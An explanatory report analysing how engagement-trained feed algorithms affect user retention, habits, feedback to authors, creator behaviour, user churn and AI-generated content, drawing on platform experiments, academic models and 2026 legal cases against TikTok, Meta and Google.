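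In a simulation based on recorded data, a version of the system that minimised only the gap before the next visit brought users back after 2.001 days on average. A version that also counted later gaps, with a γ of 0.9, brought them back after 1.961 days, about 2% sooner. The full system, which had several additions to cope with noisy and delayed rewards, brought them back after 1.892 days.

Cai and colleagues then randomly assigned real Kuaishou users to the new system or to a standard method for tuning ranking weights. After about 100 days, people with the new system opened the app 0.45% more often, and 0.2% more of them used it on a given day. For someone who opens the app five times a day, 0.45% is one extra visit about every six weeks. Kuaishou later reported 400 million daily users, and 0.2% of that is 800,000 people.

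The test compared two training methods, so it can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding returns and how much from a better optimiser. Cai and colleagues also don't report what happened to exposure, so the people who returned sooner may have seen better videos, more addictive ones or just a different mix.

Treating retention as a sign of satisfaction is reasonable up to a point, but the gap between visits is an odd measure of it. Someone who watches for an hour every evening has gaps of 23 hours. Someone who watches for ten minutes six times a day watches just as much, with gaps averaging under four hours. A reward for shorter gaps favours the second pattern, although many people would rather watch for an hour in the evening than check their phones all day.

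### Habits and growing use

If social media use is habit-forming, bringing someone back once also increases their later use. Allcott and colleagues paid some participants to use social media less for a limited period, and found that these participants still used it less after the payments stopped. This suggests that using an app today makes people use it more later. The researchers also found that people don't give enough weight to habit formation when deciding how much to use an app, and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

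Suppose each extra visit causes 0.3 of an extra visit the next day, which causes 0.09 the day after, and so on. One notification that brings someone back then produces about 1.43 visits in total (1 / (1 − 0.3)). A long-horizon algorithm would be rewarded for all of them, while the user who taps on the notification is probably thinking only about the first. The experiment can't show how much of the habit comes from timing, because it varied what people were paid, not their feeds or notifications.

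In the donated TikTok histories, use grew over the first months. On their first active day, participants spent an average of 29 minutes on TikTok and watched 107 videos. From about day 80 they watched over 200 videos a day, and after 120 active days they were spending more than 50 minutes a day. The pattern was the same among the 26% of participants whose records covered all 120 days.

The near-doubling may not hold for a typical newcomer, because everyone in the study was still using TikTok when the researchers recruited them in early 2022. People who had already quit are missing. The figures also leave out days when people didn't open the app. And since the study has no comparison group, the growth could have many causes, such as habit or a larger supply of videos.

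Daily time grew while the share of videos watched to the end stayed flat, so people don't seem to have stayed longer because each video held their attention better. But the share of videos they liked from accounts they didn't follow rose from 6% to 12%, which is consistent with better recommendations or people learning to train their feeds.

Heavy use isn't necessarily compulsive. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 people, 107 of whom donated their TikTok data, and found that those with higher addiction levels reported using TikTok more intensely. This correlation would appear whether TikTok made people compulsive or compulsive people were drawn to TikTok.

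### Autoplay, endless scrolling and the law

Autoplay and endless scrolling also affect when people stop, but designers chose these features, and they work without data about the user. Retraining an algorithm on different behaviour could change the strategies it has learned, but videos would still start by themselves. The difference between a designed feature and a learned strategy is less clear when a company keeps a feature because it did better in an A/B test. Features and strategies can also work together, since someone is more likely to sit through dull videos if the next one starts without a tap.

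Legal cases have focused on these features. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the EU's Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces against the largest platforms. It reasoned that endlessly rewarding people with new content can push them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It wanted TikTok to disable endless scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender (Computer Weekly, *European Commission*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them. In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about autoplay and endless scrolling on Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*).

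A further finding, on 6 November, concerned behaviour closer to what an algorithm might learn. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that it is about TikTok repeatedly recommending similar videos based on people's past behaviour, which can lead them through harmful sequences about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok failed to assess and reduce this risk. The Commission can conclude this without showing that the algorithm chose the sequences because they kept people watching.

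The main US verdict is the one against Meta and Google in March 2026. IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction* reports that the jury voted 10–2 on every count for K.G.M., a 20-year-old who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyer had argued that the companies designed their platforms to space out rewards in a pattern that creates dependence, which is the spacing strategy chosen by people rather than learned by an algorithm. But the jury considered algorithmic recommendations together with endless scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters, so the verdict doesn't establish what the recommendations did alone.

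In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Both companies deny designing their services to addict young people. Meta says no single app can explain teenagers' mental health, and Google says YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Snap, a defendant in other cases, planned to argue that Snapchat is mainly for messaging, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026).

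The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* explains that the companies also rely on Section 230, a federal law they say protects them from claims about what users post. This gives plaintiffs a reason to focus on scrolling and autoplay, which don't depend on any particular post, and to say less about how the algorithm orders what people see.

Thousands of other lawsuits are still pending, but most of those that came up for trial have ended in settlements or withdrawals. In August, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state and to change Facebook and Instagram. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) values the settlements at up to $18 billion. A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers who blamed autoplay and endless scrolling for their compulsive habits, might have tested the companies' defence again. But Meta settled with both plaintiffs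 in October, and CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November.

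## Choosing who sees and answers whose posts

People return to an app partly to see how others have responded to their posts. A feed algorithm affects those responses by selecting whose feeds each post appears in. The author may hear mostly from people who agree, mostly from people who object, or from nobody.

X's published ranker scores posts separately for each reader rather than picking an audience for each post. A post's audience is everyone in whose feed it scored high enough. The author can't see those rankings, only the likes and replies, which she could easily mistake for general opinion.

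### Chollet's list

In a series of tweets, *Please show some conscience*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2018) warned that Facebook could decide whose political posts people see "and who will see yours". The company could observe its users and keep adjusting their feeds until they expressed the opinions it wanted. Chollet, who worked for Google at the time, thought this hadn't happened yet because the technology was too weak, with most advertising systems still relying on simple statistical models.

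He lists five techniques for such a system. The table describes roughly how each would work in a feed, and whether it could also help an algorithm trained only on engagement.

| Technique | How it would work | Would it raise engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity reinforcement | A view appears alongside signs of a group the reader identifies with | Yes, if readers respond more to posts about their own group |
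| Negative social reinforcement | A post meets people who will attack it | Yes, at once, through their replies |
| Positive social reinforcement | A post meets people who will approve of it | Yes, if approval brings the author back |
| Sampling bias | The reader sees a misleading share of posts supporting a view | As a side effect, if one side's posts get more responses from that reader |
| Argument personalisation | The reader gets the argument most likely to persuade them | Only if persuaded people engage more later |

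Chollet's list assumes that someone controls the system and wants users to hold a particular opinion. A controller who wanted people to oppose a new tax would send only the posts supporting it to hostile readers. An engagement algorithm would send posts on both sides to hostile readers, as long as those readers replied, so the attacks wouldn't push opinion in any particular direction.

Argument personalisation depends most on what controls it. An algorithm trained on replies would learn to select irritating arguments over convincing ones, because a reader who is completely convinced may have nothing to add, while an irritated one may write three replies.

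The platform experiments on feedback to authors concern only the two kinds of social reinforcement, and none involved a target opinion. There is no such evidence from a deployed system for identity reinforcement, sampling bias or argument personalisation. Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube's recommendations lean towards a user's politics, which could make a view look more popular than it is. But their audit used automated accounts, so it could not measure whether the recommendations change what users believe about other people's opinions.

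### Friendly and hostile readers

Take a post arguing that a town should close its main street to cars. The figures below are invented, but the points use X's August 2026 weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply.

| Shown to 100 readers who | Likes | Replies | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Disagree | 1 | 5 | 25.5 |

The post scores higher for people who disagree with it, so it is more likely to appear in their feeds. This would happen whenever a reply was worth more than 2.25 likes, and X's weights made a reply worth ten likes. An algorithm that predicts only immediate responses can therefore give the author a hostile audience, even without data on how she reacts.

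Hostile replies can attract further engagement. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, ran a field experiment on Facebook with posts for a racial justice organisation, reaching about a million American users. They randomly varied whether comments appeared beneath the posts and which side the comments took. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and link clicks by 15% to 43% compared with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect. Because the researchers arranged the comments, the experiment shows that opposing comments can increase engagement, but not that Facebook's algorithm selects for them.

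A friendly audience can also increase engagement, but later. Suppose the street post's author has a 60% chance of posting again after a friendly reception and a 40% chance after a hostile one. The friendly audience produces 15.5 fewer points now but makes another post 20 percentage points more likely, which is worthwhile if her next post would produce more than 77.5 points. An algorithm can discover this only if it counts her future posts in some way, either through long-horizon training or because engineers have added a term for authors to the ranking score.

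The 60% and 40% could also be reversed for some people. For example, an author under attack may come back several times that evening to defend herself.

### What the author learns about other people

If the street post reaches both the 100 supporters and the 100 opponents in the table, it gets 11 likes, 10 of them from supporters, and 6 replies, 5 of them from opponents. An author who reads her replies would conclude that most people are against her, although her audience was evenly split.

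Ranking can increase this distortion. If the post reaches only the supporters, she gets ten likes and one kind reply, and may decide that everyone sensible agrees with her. If it reaches only the opponents, she gets five objections and one like. She cannot tell in either case how many people on the other side never saw the post.

She may also misjudge how angry her critics are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about messages they had just posted, then asked other people to judge the posters' outrage. The observers consistently overestimated it. They weren't the targets of the messages, but there's little reason to expect a target to judge more calmly.

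Other readers also see the replies. In a separate survey experiment, Donati and Song found that opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation. A few determined critics could therefore change the views of a much larger audience, while the author would see only that her post had done well.

### Likes as a reward for posting

If approval brings authors back, people should post sooner when they have been getting more likes. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues tested this in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), using more than a million posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening.

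Their model comes from research on how quickly rats press a lever for food. Posting again soon takes effort, but waiting means missing likes. In a simple version of this trade-off, with τ as the gap between posts, the effort cost is C/τ and the cost of waiting is R̄τ, where R̄ is the average rate of likes. The total cost is lowest when

τ = √(C / R̄)

Four times as many likes would then halve the gap. A 1% increase in likes would shorten it by about 0.5%.

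The real relationship was somewhat weaker. On Instagram, a 1% increase in the estimated reward rate was associated with a 0.34% shorter gap between posts. The gap was about 18%, or eight hours, shorter when the reward rate was high than when it was low. The learning model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model in which likes made no difference.

People might post more and get more likes for the same reason, such as being on holiday somewhere photogenic. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that appeared to come from other participants. Gaps between posts were 10.9% longer when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19. This is good evidence that getting more likes makes people post again sooner, at least over 25 minutes when they have little else to do.

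Posting also depends on habit. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on the posting records of 2,696 Twitter users. Models that combined reward learning with habit fitted best, and also did better than Lindström and colleagues' model. People tended to post again sooner after a post that got more likes than usual. But the most frequent posters relied more on habit, so an algorithm would probably gain less by sending approval to them than to people who post occasionally. Turner and colleagues found no relationship between users' wellbeing and how much they relied on reward or habit.

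### Learning to express outrage

Likes can also affect what people say. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used a classifier to label which of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users expressed outrage. They defined outrage as a feeling such as anger or disgust at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish.

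When a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual likes and shares one day, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. Someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day would post one extra every three to five days. The analysis adjusted for the user's recent outrage, how much they tweeted and the feedback on their other tweets. But a scandal that grows over two days could increase both the likes and the later outrage, and the adjustments may not fully account for this.

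Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues also ran two experiments in a simulated Twitter environment, with 240 participants in total, and again found that positive feedback made later outrage more likely. They suggest that the small daily effect could add up over time. It probably doesn't compound at 2% a day, because they found that recent feedback mattered less to users with longer histories on Twitter.

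In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was more common, people were less sensitive to feedback and seem to have copied others in their network instead. An algorithm could influence outrage there through the tweets people read as well as the likes they receive.

An engagement algorithm could teach this lesson just by showing angry tweets to people who tend to like them. The study didn't vary the ranking in either the Twitter records or the simulated environment, so it can't show how much of the reward came from an algorithm's choice of audience.

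### Giving authors more feedback on Facebook and LinkedIn

*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Facebook randomly chose 2% of content producers and showed their posts to more of their followers. These producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a control group, and posted 0.19% more.

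If the Instagram relationship held here, 26% more likes would have shortened the gaps between posts by about 9% and so raised posting by about 10%, roughly fifty times the measured effect. The two groups of users differ, and the test may have been too short to change what producers expected. Still, the comparison suggests that studies of posting histories greatly overstate how much a platform can gain just by increasing everyone's likes.

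The gain is larger if the platform can identify the producers who respond most to engagement. When Lada and colleagues divided producers by the most informative feature in their model, posting rose by about 1.5% in the more responsive group and 0.11% in the other, though both estimates were imprecise. Facebook then used a model of this kind in its feed to score each producer on how much more they would post in response to engagement.

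The score can change which posts readers see. In a small example, two readers each have time for one post today and one tomorrow. Ann's post is worth 0.8 to either reader, but she won't post tomorrow whatever happens. Ben's is worth 0.5, and he will post again if at least one person responds. Showing Ann's post to both readers yields 1.6 today and nothing tomorrow. If one reader sees Ben's post instead, today's total falls to 1.3, but both readers get a new post worth 0.5 tomorrow. With tomorrow's value multiplied by 0.9, the total over both days is 2.2, which is higher because giving one reader a worse post today keeps Ben posting.

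LinkedIn built the same idea directly into its ranking score. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, give the formula as

score = α × (value to the reader) + (1 − α) × (probability that the reader responds) × (value of a response to the author)

The number α sets the balance between readers and authors. The first version valued a response at e^(−a), where a is the number of responses the author could expect without it. That value is 1 if the author expects no other responses, 0.37 if they expect one, and 0.05 if they expect three. A later version instead estimated how much an extra response would raise the author's chance of posting again.

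By design, the formula raises a neglected author's post most in the feeds of people likely to respond to it, because the second term includes the reader's probability of responding. LinkedIn counted likes, comments and reshares together as feedback, so a critical comment could in principle count as encouragement.

The benefit is hard to detect with an ordinary A/B test of readers' feeds, because each author's readers fall into both groups. LinkedIn's engineers instead selected a sample of authors and changed the feeds of each author's connections. Without a test like this, a company is unlikely to select for the strategy by accident.

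The first version increased the number of authors who kept posting from week to week by 5.26%, compared with a feed that had no term for authors. The later version added 3.5%, which wasn't statistically significant, but it increased the number of people who got a response by 4.9%. Tu and colleagues report that LinkedIn fully deployed it. Another LinkedIn test, in *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019), moved attention from popular authors to neglected ones. Across both those who gained attention and those who lost it, the change made people 0.3% more likely to contribute new content and 1% more likely to like existing posts. Both results had a p-value of 0.09, so either could fairly easily be due to chance.

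These experiments are strong evidence that platforms can and do adjust the feedback authors receive to get more posts. They varied the amount of feedback but not its friendliness. The kind of approval may matter too, since *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), a study of Reddit, found that the effects of positive feedback depended on its form and on who received it.

### When friends went missing from replies on X

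X seems to have changed who sees people's posts by accident. On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then its head of product, announced a boost to the visibility of people's posts among their "mutuals", the followers they follow back. He said the algorithm had been missing data on mutuals, so friends appeared less often in people's replies. The reply section had come to feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize", he said in the statement, which Social Media Today quotes.

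According to Bier's account, nobody chose this. The information may have been lost when X removed every hand-engineered feature from its ranker, a change it announced in January, though Bier didn't say so. Without that information, the ranker was less likely to show a post to the author's friends, so strangers made up more of the audience. The ranker may also have learned that strangers were more likely to argue, especially as X weighted replies heavily, but the missing information would be enough to explain the change.

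Bier also expected the boost to help clusters form around shared interests, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). He gave no figures in the announcement for how many replies had come from strangers or how hostile they were.

There is a little evidence about what readers saw. *Twitter thoughts for you* (2026), a blog post, reports that accounts its author followed supplied 27% of his "For You" feed in April and 37% of its first 300 items after the change. This is only one person's feed, and X could have changed other things in those three months. Some users quoted in the post were delighted to see their friends again. One liked their mutuals but complained that they now saw nothing else.

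## Changing what creators make and which users stay

Over months, a feed algorithm's choices change both the posts available to it and the people who still use the app. Creators make more of whatever gets views, and some users who dislike the result leave. This can happen even if the algorithm doesn't predict these effects, because each retraining uses whatever posts and users remain.

### Niches, or one style for everyone

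Creators might respond to a personalised feed by serving different niches or by all making the same kind of content. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) shows that which happens depends partly on the cost of making content that pleases different audiences at once.

In their model, each user has a list of tastes and each item has a list of qualities. The match between the two lists, calculated as in X's Phoenix model, gives the item's value to the user. The platform shows each user the item with the highest value. Each creator makes one item, earns one point for every user who sees it, and pays

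cost = (size of the item)^β

The size measures overall quality, for instance as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The exponent β is at least 1 and sets how steeply the cost rises with quality.

Suppose one user cares only about cooking and another only about travel. A cooking video worth x to the first user costs x^β to make. A video worth x to both users has a size of √2 × x, so it costs 2^(β/2) times as much, or about 1.4 times if β is 1 and four times if β is 4. The broader video reaches twice as many people, so it costs less per viewer only when β is below 2.

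This rough calculation gives the same threshold as the paper's proof. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that creators in this example can all settle on one genre, meaning the same proportions of cooking and travel, only when β is 2 or less. Above 2, they spread across many genres. The number of creators doesn't affect the threshold. Creators who specialise can make a profit because they face less competition within each genre, whereas competition eliminates profits when all creators share one genre.

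An algorithm that matches people to items well can therefore make the supply of content more varied. But creators in this model can get recommended only by making something that suits the user, which rules out clickbait by assumption.

### How bait and quality can rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators choose both how good to make a post and how many "gaming tricks" to put in it, such as a teasing headline or offensive wording. In one simple version of their model:

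- engagement = quality + tricks
- value to the user = quality − tricks/t + α
- cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

The number t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value to them of a post made with no effort. Tricks take less effort than quality, so γ is below 1. A creator earns one point if the platform shows their post. The platform leaves out posts with a negative value to the user, who wouldn't read them, and picks the one with the most engagement from the rest.

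Creators therefore add tricks until the user is about to turn away. They also raise quality, but mainly because users tolerate more tricks in a better post, so the best-made posts end up with the most tricks.

Suppose there are two creators, tricks cost nothing, and α and t are both 1. On average, the post that the user sees then has these properties:

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the user |
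|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Creators work equally hard under both kinds of ranking, but users get no benefit from ranking by engagement. Random choice gives creators no reason to make any effort, yet users are better off with it than with engagement ranking. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this is always true if all users have the same tolerance and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users gain nothing from either method. When users differ in tolerance, either method can be better for them.

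So the comparison with random choice depends heavily on α. On a real service, a random post made without effort may well be spam, which would make α negative. The model also assumes that readers can judge a post before they open it. Real clickbait works because readers can't do this, so engagement ranking could leave them with less than the zero in the table.

Raising the effort that tricks require to half that of quality (γ = 0.5) lowers the average quality of the post shown from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators put effort into tricks that they would have put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, as X has done, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game it. But in this example, the user's gain rises from 0 to about 0.08 when tricks take more effort. Publishing the formula could therefore bring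 better-made posts with so much bait that users gain nothing from the improvement.

Ranking by engagement can even reduce a company's engagement. If users' tolerance for tricks varies widely, each creator can realistically win over only a small group, so creators have little reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which a platform would get more engagement if it ranked by quality instead. In their model, this can't happen when all users are alike.

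They also looked for the link between tricks and quality in Milli and colleagues' Twitter survey data on 1,730 people. They measured a post's tricks by its author's anger and its quality by its number of likes. The two had a weak positive rank correlation, 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are a poor measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. The same correlation would appear if angry posts were no better made than others but attracted more likes.

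### What creators have changed

The clearest report of a change in tone comes from Facebook's 2018 switch to rewarding comments. According to internal documents described by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. This is the party's own estimate, and a party has an incentive to blame Facebook for its negativity.

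Jagadeesan and colleagues cite reporting that musicians changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment structure. These two influences are hard to separate, because a musician who is paid per play has a reason to write shorter songs whatever the algorithm recommends.

The Straits Times' *Instagram ramps up video strategy in escalating TikTok, YouTube rivalry* reports that Instagram doesn't recommend Reels, its short videos, to new viewers if they run over three minutes. Comedians, podcasters and video bloggers have therefore had to send viewers to other services for longer material. In October 2026 Instagram began testing a format for videos of up to 90 minutes with tens of thousands of American creators, partly to keep those viewers. The three-minute limit changed what creators made and where they published it, but Instagram's staff presumably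 chose the limit, so it isn't a strategy an algorithm learned.

None of these cases has a comparison group. Facebook and LinkedIn randomised how much attention some creators received, but they measured how often people posted, not whether the posts became angrier or shorter. A better test would change the ranking for a random set of creators and compare what they made over the next few months with what a control group made. Even that might understate the effect, because creators in the control group could copy whatever was working for the others.

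### Losing the users who are hardest to engage

Suppose an app has 60 moderate users, who each give it 4 units of engagement a week, and 40 heated users, who enjoy an argument and give it 10. The company then fills everyone's feed with heated content. The heated users now give 12 units each. The moderates still give 4, but ten of them leave every month until only 30 remain.

| Time | Moderate users | Total engagement | Mean per remaining user |
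|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | 640 | 6.40 |
| Just after it | 60 | 720 | 7.20 |
| One month later | 50 | 680 | 7.56 |
| Two months later | 40 | 640 | 8.00 |
| Three months later | 30 | 600 | 8.57 |

A company that tracks engagement per active user would consider this change a success, since the mean has risen by a third. After one month, total engagement is also still 6% higher than before, and a company that tracks the total would consider the change a failure only if it waited more than two months.

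An A/B test can avoid part of the problem by averaging over everyone assigned to the new feed and counting those who left as zero. After three months, this average is 6.0 units per person, compared with 6.4 in a control group that kept the old feed. But a company that cares only about total engagement would still accept losing users if the heated ones responded strongly enough. If they gave 14 units each instead of 12, the total would settle at 680, even though 30 people would still have left.

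The change is also hard to reverse. If the company restores the old feed after three months, the remaining moderates produce 120 units of engagement and the heated users drop back to 400, for a total of 520. The heated feed gets 600 from the same users, so a test among them would favour it, even though the old feed produced 640 before anyone left. Heated users also now supply 80% of the engagement the algorithm trains on, up from 62.5%.

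A long-horizon algorithm might avoid driving moderate users away. In a simple model, a user who produces e units of engagement a week and has a probability s of staying for another week produces e/(1 − s) units on average before leaving. Suppose heated content raises a moderate user's weekly engagement from 4 to 5 but lowers s from 0.98 to 0.95. Their expected total falls from 200 to 100. A short-horizon algorithm would still show them heated content because it raises weekly engagement, while a long-horizon one would keep their feed calm and show the heated content to users who like it. Keeping their feed calm wouldn't help if moderate users were leaving because of heated users' replies to their posts.

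Whether a platform gains by driving users away also depends on personalisation. In one of Immorlica and colleagues' examples, a user quits if a post's value to them is negative. If all posts have a quality of 0.5 and α is 1, users with a tolerance of 1 quit when tricks exceed 1.5, while users with a tolerance of 4 stay until tricks exceed 6. With 60 sensitive users and 40 tolerant ones, an app that shows everyone the same posts gets 200 units of engagement by stopping at 1.5 and 260 by going up to 6, even though it loses the 60 sensitive users. The platform in the paper has no such incentive for a given set of posts, because it can match each post to a user who will tolerate it.

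Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service lost nearly every type of user. A case closer to a real example is Pinterest's one-second penalty, which lowered retention among less regular users.

### Feeds made by AI

Creators need time to notice what a feed rewards and to adapt. A system that generated its own videos could adapt much faster. Suppose the share of viewers who finish an AI-generated video varies between versions, following a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the system could predict this share perfectly and pick the best version, its picks would average about 58% when choosing from ten versions and about 66% when choosing from a thousand. If quality and tricks contributed equally and independently to the variation, half of that improvement would come from tricks.

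The best-known AI feeds don't work like this, because people still ask for each item. Meta launched Vibes inside its Meta AI app in September 2025. Users generate short videos or remix those in the feed, all with Meta's AI tools, according to Kumari (2026), in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*. By February 2026 Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico.

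Meta said Vibes had started strongly but gave no usage figures. It did report that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app had tripled in a year. Social Media Today's *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App* calls this a little misleading, because people had no simple way to make AI videos there until Vibes launched. There seems to be little public information about how Vibes has done since. In July Meta released Pocket. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*, describes it as an app where people use AI to make small games and browse a feed of games made by others.

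People downloaded OpenAI's Sora, a similar app for AI videos, more than a million times within a week and a half of its launch in September 2025. Downloads fell from an estimated 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million by February, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, and the product has been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

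Downloads measure how many new users arrive, not how long existing ones stay, so the fall in downloads doesn't show that people got tired of AI videos. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) attributes some of the lost interest to OpenAI's restrictions on videos of celebrities. It also relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the closure would free resources for the company's next models. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* suggests that Sora may return.

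Most research on "generative recommenders" isn't about algorithms that make content. Kuaishou's OneRec, for example, generates codes that identify existing videos, so it still depends on people to supply the videos. An algorithm that also made the videos would break the assumption in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model that each creator makes a single item. If it could make a different item for each user, it wouldn't have to choose between the cook and the traveller. If production costs instead fell by the same proportion for everyone, the model predicts better items but no more specialisation, because β would stay the same.

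AI content can also drive human creators away, which leaves the algorithm with fewer original works to recommend. Clubic's *Instagram et Facebook perdent des artistes à cause de l’IA* summarises CNN interviews with artists who had closed their Meta accounts or removed their work. One British watercolourist found someone selling AI copies of his paintings through fake artist profiles, which he said had hundreds of thousands of followers. Other artists objected to new terms that they feared would let Meta train AI on the websites they linked to. Meta suspended those terms in November. The interviews don't show how many artists have left, and the ranking algorithm was only part of their complaint.

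### How much synthetic content people see

Meta's tripling figure measures how much content people generated, not how much users saw. To measure exposure, researchers have to identify AI content in real feeds. Platforms rely on labels and metadata to do this, but Engadget's *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* notes that these can disappear when someone edits or re-uploads a file.

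Missing labels can hide amplification completely. Suppose AI videos make up 20% of an algorithmic feed and 10% of a chronological one, so the true amplification is 2. If many of the AI videos in the algorithmic feed are re-uploads, perhaps only a quarter of them still have labels, compared with half in the chronological feed. A researcher who counted labels would find that 5% of videos in each feed were labelled and conclude that the algorithm made no difference.

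The same problem limits users' control over their feeds. Pinterest lets people reduce AI content by category, and TikTok is testing a slider that does the same, but neither can filter out AI content it fails to detect. LinkedIn introduced software in July 2026 to detect low-quality AI posts and reduce their reach. Engadget found no dedicated setting for reducing AI content on Instagram, Facebook, YouTube or X, and suggests skipping AI posts quickly so that the algorithm learns to show fewer of them.

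On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that it would limit the reach of unlabelled realistic AI content on Facebook and Instagram. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that creators can regain eligibility for recommendations by adding the label, and that obviously unreal videos, such as cartoon dramas about fruit, are exempt. The rule gives creators a reason to label AI content but not to make less of it. If it works, the labelled share of the feed will rise even if the amount of AI content stays the same, so comparing that share before and after December won't show whether users' exposure to AI content has changed.

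## What changing the target does to the strategies

Labelling rules like Meta's affect one kind of content. A company can instead change the measure it trains its algorithm to increase, which affects every strategy the old measure rewarded. The table lists the main alternatives to clicks, likes and replies.

| Target or rule | What it weakens | What it leaves | What it may encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
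| Viewing time or complete reading | Clickbait that people quickly abandon | Compulsive viewing, absorbing arguments | Padding and suspense |
| Survey answers | Videos that people watch but rate badly | Content matched to a weakness, timing of rewards | Lowering people's expectations |
| Values the user chooses | Posts that rank high only for provoking replies | Any bias in how the platform gathers candidates | Posts that parade those values |
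| Approval across political divides | Attacks on the other party | Temptations unrelated to politics | Bland posts, or pressure towards agreement |
| Path-specific objectives | Planned changes to users' opinions | Unplanned changes | Errors from a bad forecast of users' opinions |
| No profiling | Content matched to one person's weaknesses | Clickbait with wide appeal | The same hits for everyone |

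### YouTube's move from clicks to viewing time

In 2011 YouTube's engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks on videos. Views rose sharply, but people often hopped quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. In 2012 the company began to favour videos that people kept watching. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube conceded that the old system had rewarded success at attracting clicks, and joked about cleavage in thumbnails. When it extended the change from suggested videos to search, YouTube described its experimental results as "less clicking, more watching".

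Switching the target from clicks to viewing time helps against clickbait because disappointed readers leave early. In the earlier example of two headlines, the plain one pleased 40 of its 50 readers and the teasing one pleased 20 of its 100. If pleased readers stay for three minutes and the others leave after ten seconds, the plain headline gets about 122 minutes of reading and the teasing one about 73. An algorithm trained on viewing time would therefore rank the plain headline first, while one trained on clicks would rank it second.

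Targeting watch time does nothing to reduce compulsive viewing, and it gives creators a reason to pad their videos. A repair video that explains the fix in three minutes can get at most three minutes of watch time per viewer. If its maker stretches it to ten minutes and puts the fix near the end, it might get six, even if every viewer would have preferred the short version.

Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube's executives were talking about rewarding videos according to "a rubric for responsibility". The company wouldn't say whether it had abandoned viewing time as a target.

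### Reading time on X

In October 2026 Elon Musk announced a similar change at X. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes two new models. One helps gather candidate posts by finding those that people read to the end. The other helps rank the candidates by predicting more accurately how long a user will look at each post. X's ranker already predicted whether a user would linger on a post, so attention isn't a new target there.

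The two models could favour different posts, as these invented figures show.

| Post | Time needed to read it | Readers who finish | Average viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke | 5 seconds | 90% | 5 seconds |
| A detailed explanation | 180 seconds | 25% | 70 seconds |
| A story with the answer in the last line | 120 seconds | 70% | 100 seconds |

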